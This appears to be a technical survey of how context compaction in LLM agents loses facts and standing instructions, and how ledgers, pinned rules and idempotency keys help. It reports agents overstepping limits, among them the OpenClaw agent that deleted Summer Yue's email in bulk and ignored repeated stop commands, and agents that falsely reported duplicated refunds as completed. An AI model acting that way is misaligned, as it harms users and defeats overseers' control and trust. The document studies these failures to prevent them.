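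Salle and colleagues argue that the agents could recover most of what they lost by rereading their own files. As with GPT-5.5 in the planning task, we can't tell from a steady score how much the agents reread. The test also covered only a few tasks per benchmark, with two runs per configuration.

In a small pilot with a coding agent, *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reports 61 cases in which the agent reread something within a session. In 24 of them, the agent had first read the content before a compaction. The other 37 can't be attributed to a compaction in between, so some rereading happens without one. Every run compacted at least once, but three runs accounted for 55 of the 61 cases and four runs had none. The worst run used about 31,600 tokens on content it had already retrieved.

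*TraceLab* (2026) found signs of compaction in 9.7% of recorded sessions of ordinary coding work with Claude and Codex. Those sessions were compacted 3.7 times on average.

Some harnesses are designed to prevent the extra lookups. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), Claude Code restores up to five files to the prompt after compaction, and another agent, Pi, keeps a running list of the files it has read and changed. The model can use the list to find where to look, and the list takes up less space than the files would.

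A harness can also make the old history searchable. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026), the agent gets a tool after the first compaction for searching a complete log for matching text. The agent can then look up facts that existed only in the history, but every search uses part of its interaction budget, and it has to guess which words to search for. If the refund agent has forgotten that it ever searched by surname, it has no particular reason to look for "surname" in the log.

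Agents don't always benefit from an archive of their history. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction, scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper tasks fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, four models later reopened material from 3.5% to 18.6% of their compactions. These shares are lower bounds and don't measure how often a model needed something it never reopened.

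### Repeating an approach that already failed

Practitioners often describe agents that retry a failed approach after compaction. *Compaction Traps* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, gives the example of an agent that can't write a file because it lacks permission. The summary includes the agent's work on output files but leaves out the error, so the agent tries the same write again. The mechanism is plausible, but the post includes no measurements of how often this happens.

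A summary can also record a failure without its cause. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) examined 24 summaries that agents wrote after failing a puzzle about moving bolts between holes. In all 24, the agents attributed the failure to problems with carrying out moves or seeing their results. No summary mentioned that the agent had run out of free holes. In 15, the agents gave instructions to resume or retest the failed plan on the next attempt, and in none did they propose a different plan. The agents had apparently never worked out the cause, so longer summaries wouldn't necessarily have included it.

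A repeated call doesn't prove that the harness deleted anything. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small language models tend to repeat a call that has just failed, even when the failure is still in the prompt. The study attributes this to the text of the failed call itself, which makes the model more likely to produce it again. Removing the failed call could help such a model, if the harness keeps a note of what went wrong.

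### When a poor memory is worse than none

DeepSeek did more work when given Liu's list of invented facts than when given no list. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) studies a different problem, in which a memory keeps a wrong answer but not the information needed to correct it.

In one example, a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2, which comes to $46. During the experiment, the model is led to accept that the pens cost $27 in total, so it calculates $55. The conversation is then compressed into a short note, and the model is told where the mistake was but not the right answer. The model can recalculate the total if the note contains the quantities and prices, even without the earlier answer, but not if the note contains only the $55 total.

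Four of the eight models tended to repeat the wrong total when given the first kind of note, but said they didn't know when given an empty one. The other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, usually declined to answer in both cases. But when Kwon required an answer in a fixed field with no option to decline, these models gave the old wrong value 72% to 100% of the time. With an empty note they never did, because they had never seen that value. Whether a lossy memory is worse than an empty one therefore depends on the model and on whether the software lets it say that it doesn't know.

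Adding unrelated text to the first kind of note didn't help, so its length wasn't the problem. Kwon recommends keeping the source and dropping any conclusion the model can work out again. Often the agent only needs to keep a reference to the source. If the refund agent's summary contains the order number, the agent can check a doubtful amount in the database.

But a summary can discourage such checks. Nguyen and colleagues argue that when most of a summary is correct, the model assumes it has everything it needs and doesn't return to the original files. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced the cause of 35 failed runs, and in 29 the action that led to the failure followed a specific entry in the summary. Earlier tool results supported only four of those entries, contradicted three, and contained no support for the other 22. The count covers only failures, so it doesn't show how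 often agents followed unsupported entries without harm.

### Deleted or overlooked?

Olivier, in *Preprint on LLM context compaction*, concludes that compaction can also fail because facts that survive it are "ignored by attention". The preprint summarises a self-funded study, *Lost in Compaction*, which placed 234 facts in conversations of 190,000 tokens and had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 compact different shares of the text. A keyword search still found 82% to 93% of the facts in the compacted part, but the models recalled only 0% to 7%. Recall of the untouched part also fell by about 20 percentage points as compaction increased.

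The study infers a failure of attention from poor recall, but a keyword match doesn't prove that the fact survived. A summary might contain both "surname" and the customer's name without connecting them. The search would then succeed even though the fact was gone.

Researchers can measure attention directly in open models. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) found that, at the end of one coding session, about 10% of the history's tokens received 65% of the attention paid to the history. This shows that attention can be selective, but not that the model missed anything it needed.

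Liu's truncation experiment gives clearer evidence about deletion, because the old turns were no longer in the prompt and the agent looked things up again. Liu acknowledges that deletion and inattention can occur in the same run. The full-history agent made fewer calls after it received a reminder of the hidden rules, which may be a sign of inattention, since nothing had been removed from its history.

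To test whether an agent repeated a lookup because the fact had been deleted or because the model failed to use it, a researcher could take a recorded run and check whether the fact was in the prompt when the agent repeated the lookup. If it was missing, the researcher could restore it in its original place and run the step again. If the agent then stops repeating the lookup, deletion was probably the cause. If the fact was there all along, the researcher could move it to the end of the prompt and rerun the step, and a change in behaviour would suggest that the model had failed to use it in its original place. *CTXAgent* (2026) uses part of this approach by recording, for each question it asks an agent, whether a compaction occurred after the agent received the relevant fact.

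Each of these tests would need many repetitions. Olivier reports that compacting the same conversation several times at temperature zero produced recall scores that differed by up to a factor of 14.

Liu's attempt to find the effect elsewhere was inconclusive. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, truncation didn't make the agent look around or check what it was carrying more often. Liu's explanation is that the agent could see what it needed again as it acted. But the agent completed only 10.0% of the tasks with the full history and 8.9% with truncation, so most runs failed either way.

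In the planning task, seven of DeepSeek's ten full-history runs also reached the 24-turn limit. The completion rate therefore partly measures how much the agent can do in 24 turns. Liu didn't test other limits, so it's unknown whether the truncated agent would have caught up in a longer run.

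## How standing instructions disappear from shortened histories

A standing instruction is a rule from the user or operator that stays in force for later turns, such as the employee's "ask me before any refund above $100". If the harness drops that sentence, the refund agent can still work through its queue of complaints, but it may pay out $150 without asking. Someone would soon notice if the harness dropped the task itself, because the agent would have nothing to do, whereas the loss of a standing instruction doesn't show until the agent does something the rule forbade.

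Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, call these rules side constraints and define them in much the same way. Removing one leaves the goal intact but changes which actions are acceptable. The rule applies until the user changes or revokes it, or until its scope ends. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to tell Sarah that he will be late and, from now on, to show him every draft before sending it. The message to Sarah is the task, while the rule about drafts also covers every later email.

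### Why summaries leave rules out

Compaction summaries are meant to let the agent continue its work, and the prompts for them are written with that aim. In its documented prompt, Anthropic asks for the current state, the next steps and what the model has learned, but doesn't mention rules. The prompt used by the coding agent Pi has a section for constraints and preferences. Either way, there is little room. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the histories they replaced. A rule from 60 turns ago has to fit alongside order numbers and unfinished refunds. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) adds that without labels marking safety rules, a summariser condenses them at the same rate as the surrounding text.

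An agent can reread a file after compaction, but a rule given in conversation may exist nowhere else. Salle and colleagues examined this on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program without copying the original, without using the internet and without wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules and the tenth omitted about two. The agent has little reason to look for a missing rule. A refund agent that has lost an order record notices the loss when it needs the delivery date, but it can issue a $150 refund without needing the rule about $100.

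### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, let the open-source agent OpenClaw work on her email. Willison (2026) reproduced her account on his blog. She had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". But it began deleting emails in bulk. A screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, then told it to stop three times in the next three minutes, while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

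Yue thinks compaction lost her instruction. She wrote that the arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. This is plausible, but her post doesn't include the summary that would confirm it. A lost instruction could explain why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it continued after she sent new messages telling it to stop.

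### A controlled version of the inbox task

Wang and colleagues built a similar test with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails. The agent had to go through all of them and suggest deletions, under the rule "don't act until I tell you to". Its deletion tool worked without an approval step. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with Pi's prompt, which OpenClaw also uses. A scripted user then sent a phrase such as "Keep going" that did not authorise any deletions.

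No session contained a deletion before compaction, but 30 of 100 did afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the rule was missing from the summary.

| After compaction | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule kept in the summary | 25 | 2 |
| Rule missing from the summary | 75 | 28 |
| Same 100 sessions, with the user restating the rule | 100 | 13 |

The agent therefore deleted emails in 37% of the sessions without the rule and 8% of those with it. These rates are less certain than they would be if each session had its own summary. Wang and colleagues ran the agent up to compaction 20 times and continued each run with five different phrases, so the 25 sessions that kept the rule come from only five summaries. They also didn't continue any session past 100,000 tokens with its full history, so some of the increase may come from the agent working for longer.

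### How often rules survive

To test more rules, Wang and colleagues built ConPACT, an evaluation suite with 15 rules of five kinds. The rules govern what the agent does, what information it reveals, how it works, how it chooses between equally good options and what form its answers take. For example, one rule forbids opening files in a confidential folder, and another requires metric units.

The researchers inserted each rule into 50 long histories from each of three settings: chat, tool use and web research. In the standard test, the rule was in the user's first message and the history was about 100,000 tokens long. After compaction, one model judged whether the shortened history still contained the rule. A second model received a request and chose between a response that followed the rule and one that broke it. The judge agreed with a human on all 50 examples they both labelled.

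On average, only 17% of the rules survived. The table shows how much this varied with the summariser, its prompt and the setting.

| Summariser and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
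| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 17% also includes two methods that don't use a summary and almost never kept the rule. Among the summarisers, the open models averaged 9% and GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50%, even though its histories were about 220,000 tokens long. Larger models may do better. On ProgramBench, the leading models Salle and colleagues tested kept about two of the three rules in their first summary.

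The chat histories were unusually hard because each one joined about 128 separate conversations, and a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first as out of date by the last. But each 100,000-token research history came from a single run, and none of the open models kept more than a fifth of the rules in those histories.

Rules survived summarization more often when the history was shorter. In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% with a 10,000-token history. The summaries stayed about the same length, so each part of a longer history got less space.

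Summaries also kept late rules more often than early ones. With Pi's prompt, gpt-oss kept 36% of the rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle of the history and 80% from the last message. Halving the history raised the share kept from the first message to 59% but barely changed the share kept from the last, at 81%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the rule and the request for a summary, which comes at the end. Summaries are therefore most likely to lose the rules a user states at the start of a long job.

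Emphasizing or repeating a rule helps somewhat. In the tool-use setting with Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss kept 9% of the plainly worded rules and 22% of those introduced as an important constraint. Repeating a rule up to about ten times raised retention quickly, but further repetition had little effect.

Wang and colleagues also collected 126 rules that people had written in GitHub issues, along with the histories of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No method of shortening the histories kept more than 28.6% of the rules. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, because agents sometimes restated a rule while they worked. The model still chose the rule-following answer 80% to 86% of the time from the shortened history, compared with 93% to 98% when the researchers added the rule back at the end. Either many of the rules required something the model would have done anyway,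 or the work described in the history already reflected them.

Salle and colleagues studied real sessions between developers and coding agents and found that compacting the history into a summary dropped instructions on how to work and what not to touch about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

### From a missing rule to a forbidden action

In ConPACT's main tests, a model chooses between two answers. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) instead measures whether agents take forbidden actions. Each run begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and continues with unrelated work. The agent then receives a request that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the recipient, amount or command in the agent's tool call.

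Chen ran nine such tasks with seven models under seven conditions, 1,323 runs in total. No agent broke the rule in the 189 runs with the full history, but agents broke it in 30% of the 189 runs with an ordinary compacted history. Agents that had never received a rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so compaction removed much of the rule's effect. The rate of violations after compaction ranged from 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 to 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0% for GLM-5.1.

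These figures depend on how heavily the history is compacted, and Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. When the limit on a summary fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also raised violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

For five of the models, a judge checked whether each shortened history still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 runs where it survived, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 runs where compaction dropped it. Some of these runs included an adversary, who can make a rule more likely to disappear by controlling text that the agent reads. Chen also tested the cause directly with GLM-5.1, which broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary.

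GLM had no violations in the main test because its own summaries kept the rules. Chen then had three models act on each other's summaries, with 15 runs per combination. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The summariser matters more than the acting model, since the averages range from 9% to 60% across summarisers and from 29% to 55% across acting models. Chen concludes that the acting model doesn't drive the failure, but it clearly makes a difference too. With DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek itself. An operator who uses a cheaper model for summaries therefore has to test that model's summaries, and can't rely on the main agent's good record with its full history.

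The increase in violations also depended heavily on the kind of rule. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation and by 6 for norms that models tend to follow from their training. For one organisation-specific rule, a limit on purchases above $100, the rise was 43 points. The norms included bans on revealing a customer's social security number and on disabling audit logs, and no agent broke either ban after compaction. Summaries may have omitted both kinds of rule, but the model needed the history only for rules it hadn't learned in training, such as a particular shop's rule that refunds above $100 need its approval.

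### When the rule is still there

No agent broke the rule in the 90 runs where Chen's judge found that it had survived. In the inbox test, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even though the user had just restated the rule. It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the rule.

The summary may have changed the task as well as dropping the rule. In one session, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, and the agent deleted ten emails. When a user restates the rule after such a summary, the prompt contains both a task that calls for deletions and a ban on acting without permission. The agent could then take "Keep going" as permission. In one of the 13 failures, it wrote its own approval-like statement and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion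 tool in the same response, and eventually deleted eight emails. Most of Chen's rules are less open to this confusion, because a recipient is either inside the company or not.

The number of opportunities also differed. Chen's agents made one decisive tool call per run, while the inbox agent could work for up to 800 turns. If an agent breaks a rule with probability *p* at each of *n* independent decisions, the chance of at least one violation is

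$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With *p* = 0.3% and *n* = 50, that is about 14%. Chen's result of 0 in 90 is compatible with a rate of up to about 3% per decision, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict, even if the change of task had no effect. Rerunning the sessions with the task description corrected in the same summaries would show how much it contributed.

A summary can also keep a rule but change it so that it no longer works. In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) distinguishes rules that disappear from rules that a summary weakens or attaches to the wrong object. The employee's sentence might be weakened to "be careful with large refunds", which lets the agent issue a $150 refund without asking, or it might become a limit on only one customer's refunds. Santos-Grueiro found much less evidence of rules being attached to the wrong object than of the other two failures.

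Losing a rule doesn't always lead to a violation either. In 90 runs with five models, Santos-Grueiro recorded no proposals of a forbidden action, but only 20 of those runs had a missing or damaged rule. Zero in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The tool descriptions also hinted at the rules in every run, so the models may have been able to infer the correct behavior from those hints.

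### Prohibitions that fade without compaction

Models can stop following standing instructions even when the harness never shortens the history. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a simulated debugging job in which nothing was removed from the history. At turn 2, each model read a file with eight formatting rules, three requiring something in every response and five forbidding something. After 5 to 25 turns, it had to write a report. The table shows, for some of the rules, how often the report followed them. Almost every figure is based on 30 trials.

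| Model | Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | No bullet points | 60% | 27% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5 | End with an audit tag | 47% | 40% | 33% |
| Gemma 4 31B | No bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% |

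Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions fade while requirements hold is too general. The decline in compliance comes mainly from the ban on bullet points and, in Mistral, the ban on code blocks. Compliance with the other three prohibitions stayed at 87% or above in all four models with detailed results. Qwen often failed to add the required audit tag, and Gemma followed every rule in these trials.

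Gamage's preferred explanation is that the growing history draws the model's attention away from the rules. The model may also copy its own earlier responses. Each response with an incident number gives it another example to follow, whereas avoiding bullet points leaves nothing visible to copy. Once the model has used bullet points, they stay in the history and encourage more. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also tested only formatting rules, and models might follow a ban on revealing passwords more reliably.

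Wang and colleagues' controls show a similar pattern across a wider range of rules. In the tool-use setting, gpt-oss chose the rule-following answer 46% of the time without any rule, 65% with the rule at the start of the full history, and 96% to 100% with the rule placed after a summary. Moving a rule closer to the decision therefore helped far more than just keeping it in the history. Gamage proposes repeating the rules every seven to ten turns, depending on the model, but doesn't report a test of this.

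### Keeping the rule in the prompt

The simplest protection is to put the rule in the system message, which harnesses usually don't compact. When Chen did this, compaction caused no increase in violations. With the same rules, violations rose by 50 points when the rules were in a user instruction, 45 points when they were in a stored memory and 33 points when they were in a tool's output. But normally only the operator controls the system message, and an operator can't anticipate every rule that a user will add during the work. A harness could copy the employee's sentence into the system message when it arrives, but this would cause a cache miss.

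Keeping the first turn protects rules that the user gives at the start. In Chen's comparison, agents broke such a rule in 38% of runs when the harness kept only recent turns and in none when it also kept the oldest. *RECAP* (2026) uses summaries but always keeps the original task prompt word for word. Keeping the opening doesn't protect a rule that comes later. Santos-Grueiro put the rule in an early message and replayed recorded histories through a method that keeps the beginning and end of the history. The rule survived in 43% of cases when the other material filled half the available space, and in none when that material was three times what would fit.

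Pinning works no matter where the rule first appears. The harness stores the exact text of the rule and inserts it again after every compaction. In Chen's main tests, this added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. Agents completed 99% of permitted actions with the pinned rule and 90% with the rule in the full history, so pinning didn't make them too cautious. But the method needs a rule it can quote, so it doesn't cover expectations the user never put into words.

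A harness with many pinned rules also has to check that they all fit. In 25 of 48 overload tests by Santos-Grueiro, the rules did not all fit, and a harness that pinned as many as it could would have called the model without some of them and given no warning. Checking the full set first let the harness stop before making the call. Even labelled rules need a check after compaction. In one set of runs in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, this check restored a missing rule in almost half of the calls.

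The harness has to recognise a rule before it can pin it. Wang and colleagues first tried adding an instruction to the summariser's prompt to preserve every lasting rule. In the chat setting, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3. A separate extractor did much better. The extractor is a small model that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting rule to a list, which the harness places after the summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the rules in the three settings, and the acting model then chose the rule-following answer 93% to 96% of the time.

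Those results come from 15 rules the researchers wrote, which explicitly said they applied for the rest of the session. Real users are often less explicit, and the extractor is instructed to discard uncertain cases, so it may miss more of their rules. It missed rules about actions most often (17% of them in chat), and these matter most for an agent with a refund tool. Because it reads only the user's messages, it also misses rules in files and tool results. The procedure adds new rules and skips duplicates, so if the employee later raised the limit to $200, both limits could end up on the list. The model can also fail to follow a rule that is on the list. A harness that checks each refund in code can block a $150 payment that nobody has approved.

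## Giving the model a record of the actions it has executed

An action record lists the actions an agent has executed and their results, and is given to the model as fact. The refund agent needs one because its context cap removes older turns from the prompt. Suppose it refunded a customer $80 in turn 3, and that turn is no longer in the prompt from call 19 on. If the complaint is still open in the queue, or the customer writes again to ask where the money is, the agent may look up the order, find a late delivery, and issue a second refund.

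An agent that forgets it has read a file uses an extra step and some tokens to read it again, but if it forgets it has issued an $80 refund and issues another, the shop loses $80 that the customer may not return.

### Where the record can live

Action records differ in who writes them and in what happens to them when the harness shortens the history:

| Form | Author | Location | After shortening |
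|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result | The tool, through the harness | The conversation | Truncation removes it. Masking leaves the call but not the result. |
| The model's notes | The acting model | Its messages, or a file | Notes in messages go with their turns. A file survives, but the model has to open it. |
| Compaction summary | Usually a model | In place of older turns | It lasts until the next rewrite, which may leave out a refund. |
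| Ledger | The harness | Outside the conversation | It survives, and the harness can add it to the next prompt. |

*StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) is an early example of the second form. Before every action in a simulated household, the model wrote down its goal, its location, what it was carrying and where it had been. With GPT-3.5, success on 134 tasks rose from 64% to 77%. Most of the gain seems to have come from the reminder of the goal. Averaged over five open models, adding the goal alone raised success from 58% to 65%, while adding the state alone left it at 58%.

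Rozanov and Rei also compared the model's notes with the state a program computed from the actions the simulation had accepted, and the two agreed 88% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but a shop wouldn't want to rely on notes with anything like that error rate to decide who has already received money. A harness can avoid the problem by writing the record itself as it runs each tool.

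A ledger can still have its own cap. Strands Agents' *Steering* documents a tool ledger whose TypeScript version keeps the newest 100 tool calls by default and drops the oldest. At one call per turn, it would drop the refund from turn 3 at turn 103. A separate component, often a second model, reads this ledger before each tool call and can cancel the call or pause it for a person. The acting model receives only that component's feedback.

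### How often recovery does harm

Like a short history, recovering from a partial failure can cause duplicates. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs of agents that write blocks of code to operate simulated apps. A block may make several changes before it fails, after which the agent rewrites it and continues. Of 143 such recoveries with a clear outcome, 30 left lasting harm. After weighting for how they drew the sample, Trofimov and Novikov estimate a rate of 24.6%.

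In most of the harmful recoveries, the agent repeated an effect, but in others it deleted a user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A rule that searches for repeated calls would find only 41% of the harm. A ledger that blocks repeats therefore helps with one common failure but not with others.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier attached to a request so that the service acts on it only once, even if the request arrives several times. The service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without repeating the action.

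The method depends on the retry having the same key, and tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* explains why agents break this requirement. Ordinary software resends a saved request, but a model writes a new one. If the refund agent gives its reason as "late delivery" the first time and "parcel arrived late" on the retry, a key calculated from the arguments will change, and the service will pay twice. The post recommends building the key from the run, the step and the tool instead.

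That works when the agent retries the same step. It doesn't prevent the second refund in the opening example, because the agent makes a new decision at a new step and so gets a new key. A key built from the complaint, such as "complaint-2-refund", would stay the same however the agent arrived at the decision. Pydantic's *Step Persistence*, the documentation for a kit that saves agents' progress, gives an example of such a key, made from an issue's number and the label to be added. The operator has to choose the key's scope carefully, because if one complaint covers two damaged items, a single key per complaint would block a legitimate second refund.

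The harness also has to do things in the right order:

1. It checks the ledger for the key. If the action has already succeeded, it returns the stored result to the model without running the tool.
2. It marks the action as pending.
3. It executes the action.
4. It records the result.

A harness that wrote to the ledger only after paying could crash before the write and leave no record of the refund. The pending mark also protects against duplicate parallel calls. If the model requests the same refund twice in one response, the database accepts only one pending entry for the key, and the other call has to wait for the first call's result.

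### A refund with an unknown outcome

Suppose the harness marks the $80 refund as pending and sends it to the payment service, but no reply arrives within 30 seconds. The request may never have reached the service. The service may have paid and the reply got lost. Or the request may still be on its way and take effect a minute later. The harness sees the same silence in all three cases, so what it does next determines how many refunds the customer receives:

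| Next step | Request lost | Reply lost | Request still on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry without a key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Check for a refund, then retry if there is none | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that checks for a refund before retrying can still issue a duplicate, because a delayed refund doesn't show up until after the check. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) measured this with a benchmark that compares agents' actions with a complete list of the effects that occurred. When the first request was still on its way, checking and then retrying produced a duplicate in 56% of the runs with leading models. In tests where the network could deliver a request again, the figure was 74%.

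Keys helped much more. When every tool that changed something accepted a key, the agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the retry. A harness that generates the keys itself could avoid both mistakes. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so their final messages can't be relied on to reveal one.

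If the payment service doesn't accept idempotency keys, no automatic retry is safe, and the ledger should show that the outcome is unknown. Pydantic handles crashes this way, with a ledger that marks each tool call as started, completed or failed. A call that started but has no recorded end may or may not have taken effect, and the developer's program has to decide what to do. It can repeat an order lookup, but a person should check a refund.

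### What the model reads

Before call 19, the harness could add a record like this to the refund agent's prompt:

```
REFUNDS IN THIS RUN
Written by the shop's software after turn 18.

Complaint 2, order 1182: $80 ALREADY PAID in turn 3.
Complaint 5, order 1207: $45 sent in turn 9, no reply.
    OUTCOME UNKNOWN. Do not send again. Ask the employee.
Complaint 8, order 1215: $150 NOT SENT.
    Waiting for the employee's approval since turn 15.
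```

The record's wording has to distinguish completed actions from pending ones. A model could read "refund $80, order 1182" as a task still to be done, in which case it will issue the refund again. Writing "already paid" removes that ambiguity. An action whose outcome is unknown also needs its own label, because "failed" would encourage the model to retry an action that may have succeeded.

The sample lists the current state of each complaint. It could instead list events in order, including every lookup, request and timeout. The sequence helps when someone investigates a mistake, but the list grows with every action, and the model has to work out the current state from it. If the shop later reversed the $80 refund, the model would have to find both events and combine them. A harness can store the events, derive the current state from them, and show the model only that state.

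Each message in a prompt also has a role, such as system, user or assistant. A record in the system message would cause a cache miss every time it was updated. A record in a user message at the end could look like something the employee wrote, so the sample states the record's source. A record in an assistant message would look like the model's own earlier claim.

In *Turning Interaction History into Execution State*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the record at the end of the prompt and regenerate it for every call. This preserves the cache and prevents old versions of the record from piling up. They didn't compare their choices with other positions, roles or wordings.

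A short record is cheap. If the refund agent adds a 40-token line every second turn, under a 50-token heading, the record adds 17,200 input tokens over 40 calls. Those tokens cost about 7 cents at the Opus 5.5 price, even without caching.

### LedgerAgent

Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026), in *LedgerAgent*, combine a ledger with a check on each action that would change something. The agents handle simulated customer-service conversations, and each turn goes as follows:

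1. When a lookup succeeds, the harness stores the returned record at a fixed address, such as `orders.1234`. A developer decides in advance which tool's results go where.
2. The harness adds all the stored records to the prompt, alongside the normal history.
3. The model writes a reply or requests a tool call.
4. If the call would change something, a program checks it against the ledger. It lets the call through, sends it back with a reason so that the model can revise it, or blocks it.

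In one retail run, a customer wanted to return a $989.70 tablet and get the refund on a Mastercard. The agent agreed and requested the refund. But the order record in the ledger showed that the customer had paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The program sent the request back to the agent with that explanation, the customer accepted a refund to the gift card, and the second request succeeded.

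The agent in that run had already looked up how the customer paid, and the information was in its prompt, but it still promised the Mastercard refund. The check prevented the error because it compared the request with a particular field instead of relying on the model to notice that field.

The tests covered 50 airline, 114 retail, 114 telecom and 20 telehealth tasks, with four attempts at each. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, without and then with LedgerAgent.

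| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.0% / 74.0% | 57.5% / 70.6% | 90.8% / 76.5% | 15.0% / 25.0% |
| GLM-5 | 66.5% / 76.0% | 61.0% / 67.1% | 80.3% / 75.9% | 20.0% / 27.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 61.5% / 63.0% | 33.6% / 58.1% | 81.8% / 74.8% | 18.8% / 28.8% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, tested only on the airline and retail tasks, improved by averages of 12.2 and 15.5 points. Uddin and colleagues emphasise the average gains, which hide a decline in telecom for all three models in the table. Telecom is the only domain where the customer can also change the shared data, so a stored record can become outdated without any action by the agent. This may explain the decline. However, GLM-5 and MiniMax succeeded on all four attempts more often with the ledger than without it.

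The telehealth results give some idea of the ledger's effect by itself, since the researchers wrote no checks for that domain. Success still rose by 7.5 to 10 points, but this is weak evidence because there were only 20 tasks.

LedgerAgent mainly records lookups. The result of an action doesn't update the stored records, so the agent has to look up the order again to see the effect of a refund. This keeps the ledger tied to the shop's database, but if the refund agent pays in turn 3 and never looks up that order again, the ledger will keep showing the order as it was before the payment. The harness logs the completed action separately, and some of the checks are meant to prevent loops, but the records in the prompt come only from lookups.

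A record of the agent's past actions also doesn't list the actions it still has to take. In 70.3% of LedgerAgent's failures, the agent left out a required action. Often it handed the customer to human support when a problem came up, although the policy still allowed it to continue.

### Stale files and repeated commands

Wang and colleagues built their layer, called Ledger, for coding agents. It tracks which parts of each file the agent has read, what the agent has changed, and which commands it has run. Each file has a counter that goes up when the agent edits that file, and a project-wide counter goes up after any edit. When the agent reads a file, Ledger saves both values. If either has changed since, the record in the prompt includes a warning that the agent's copy may be out of date.

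Ledger also checks each command before it runs. If the agent asks for a file it has already read, and neither the file nor the agent's view of it has changed, Ledger points to the earlier output instead of running the command, though it runs the command if the agent asks again. It withholds the second reading only if the earlier output is still in the prompt, so an agent whose history has been cut can read the file again. If the agent reruns a test without having edited anything, Ledger runs the test but adds a note about the repetition to the result.

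All three comparisons used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

| Agent and model | Solved without Ledger | Solved with Ledger | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5 mini | 56.2% | 64.2% | −28.9% |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 81.0% | −31.8% |
| Codex, MiniMax M2.5 | 74.8% | 78.2% | −24.4% |

Each configuration ran once, but the gains are statistically significant. Less rereading can't explain all of the gains, because in Codex unnecessary rereads fell by only 6.1% while the cost fell by almost a quarter.

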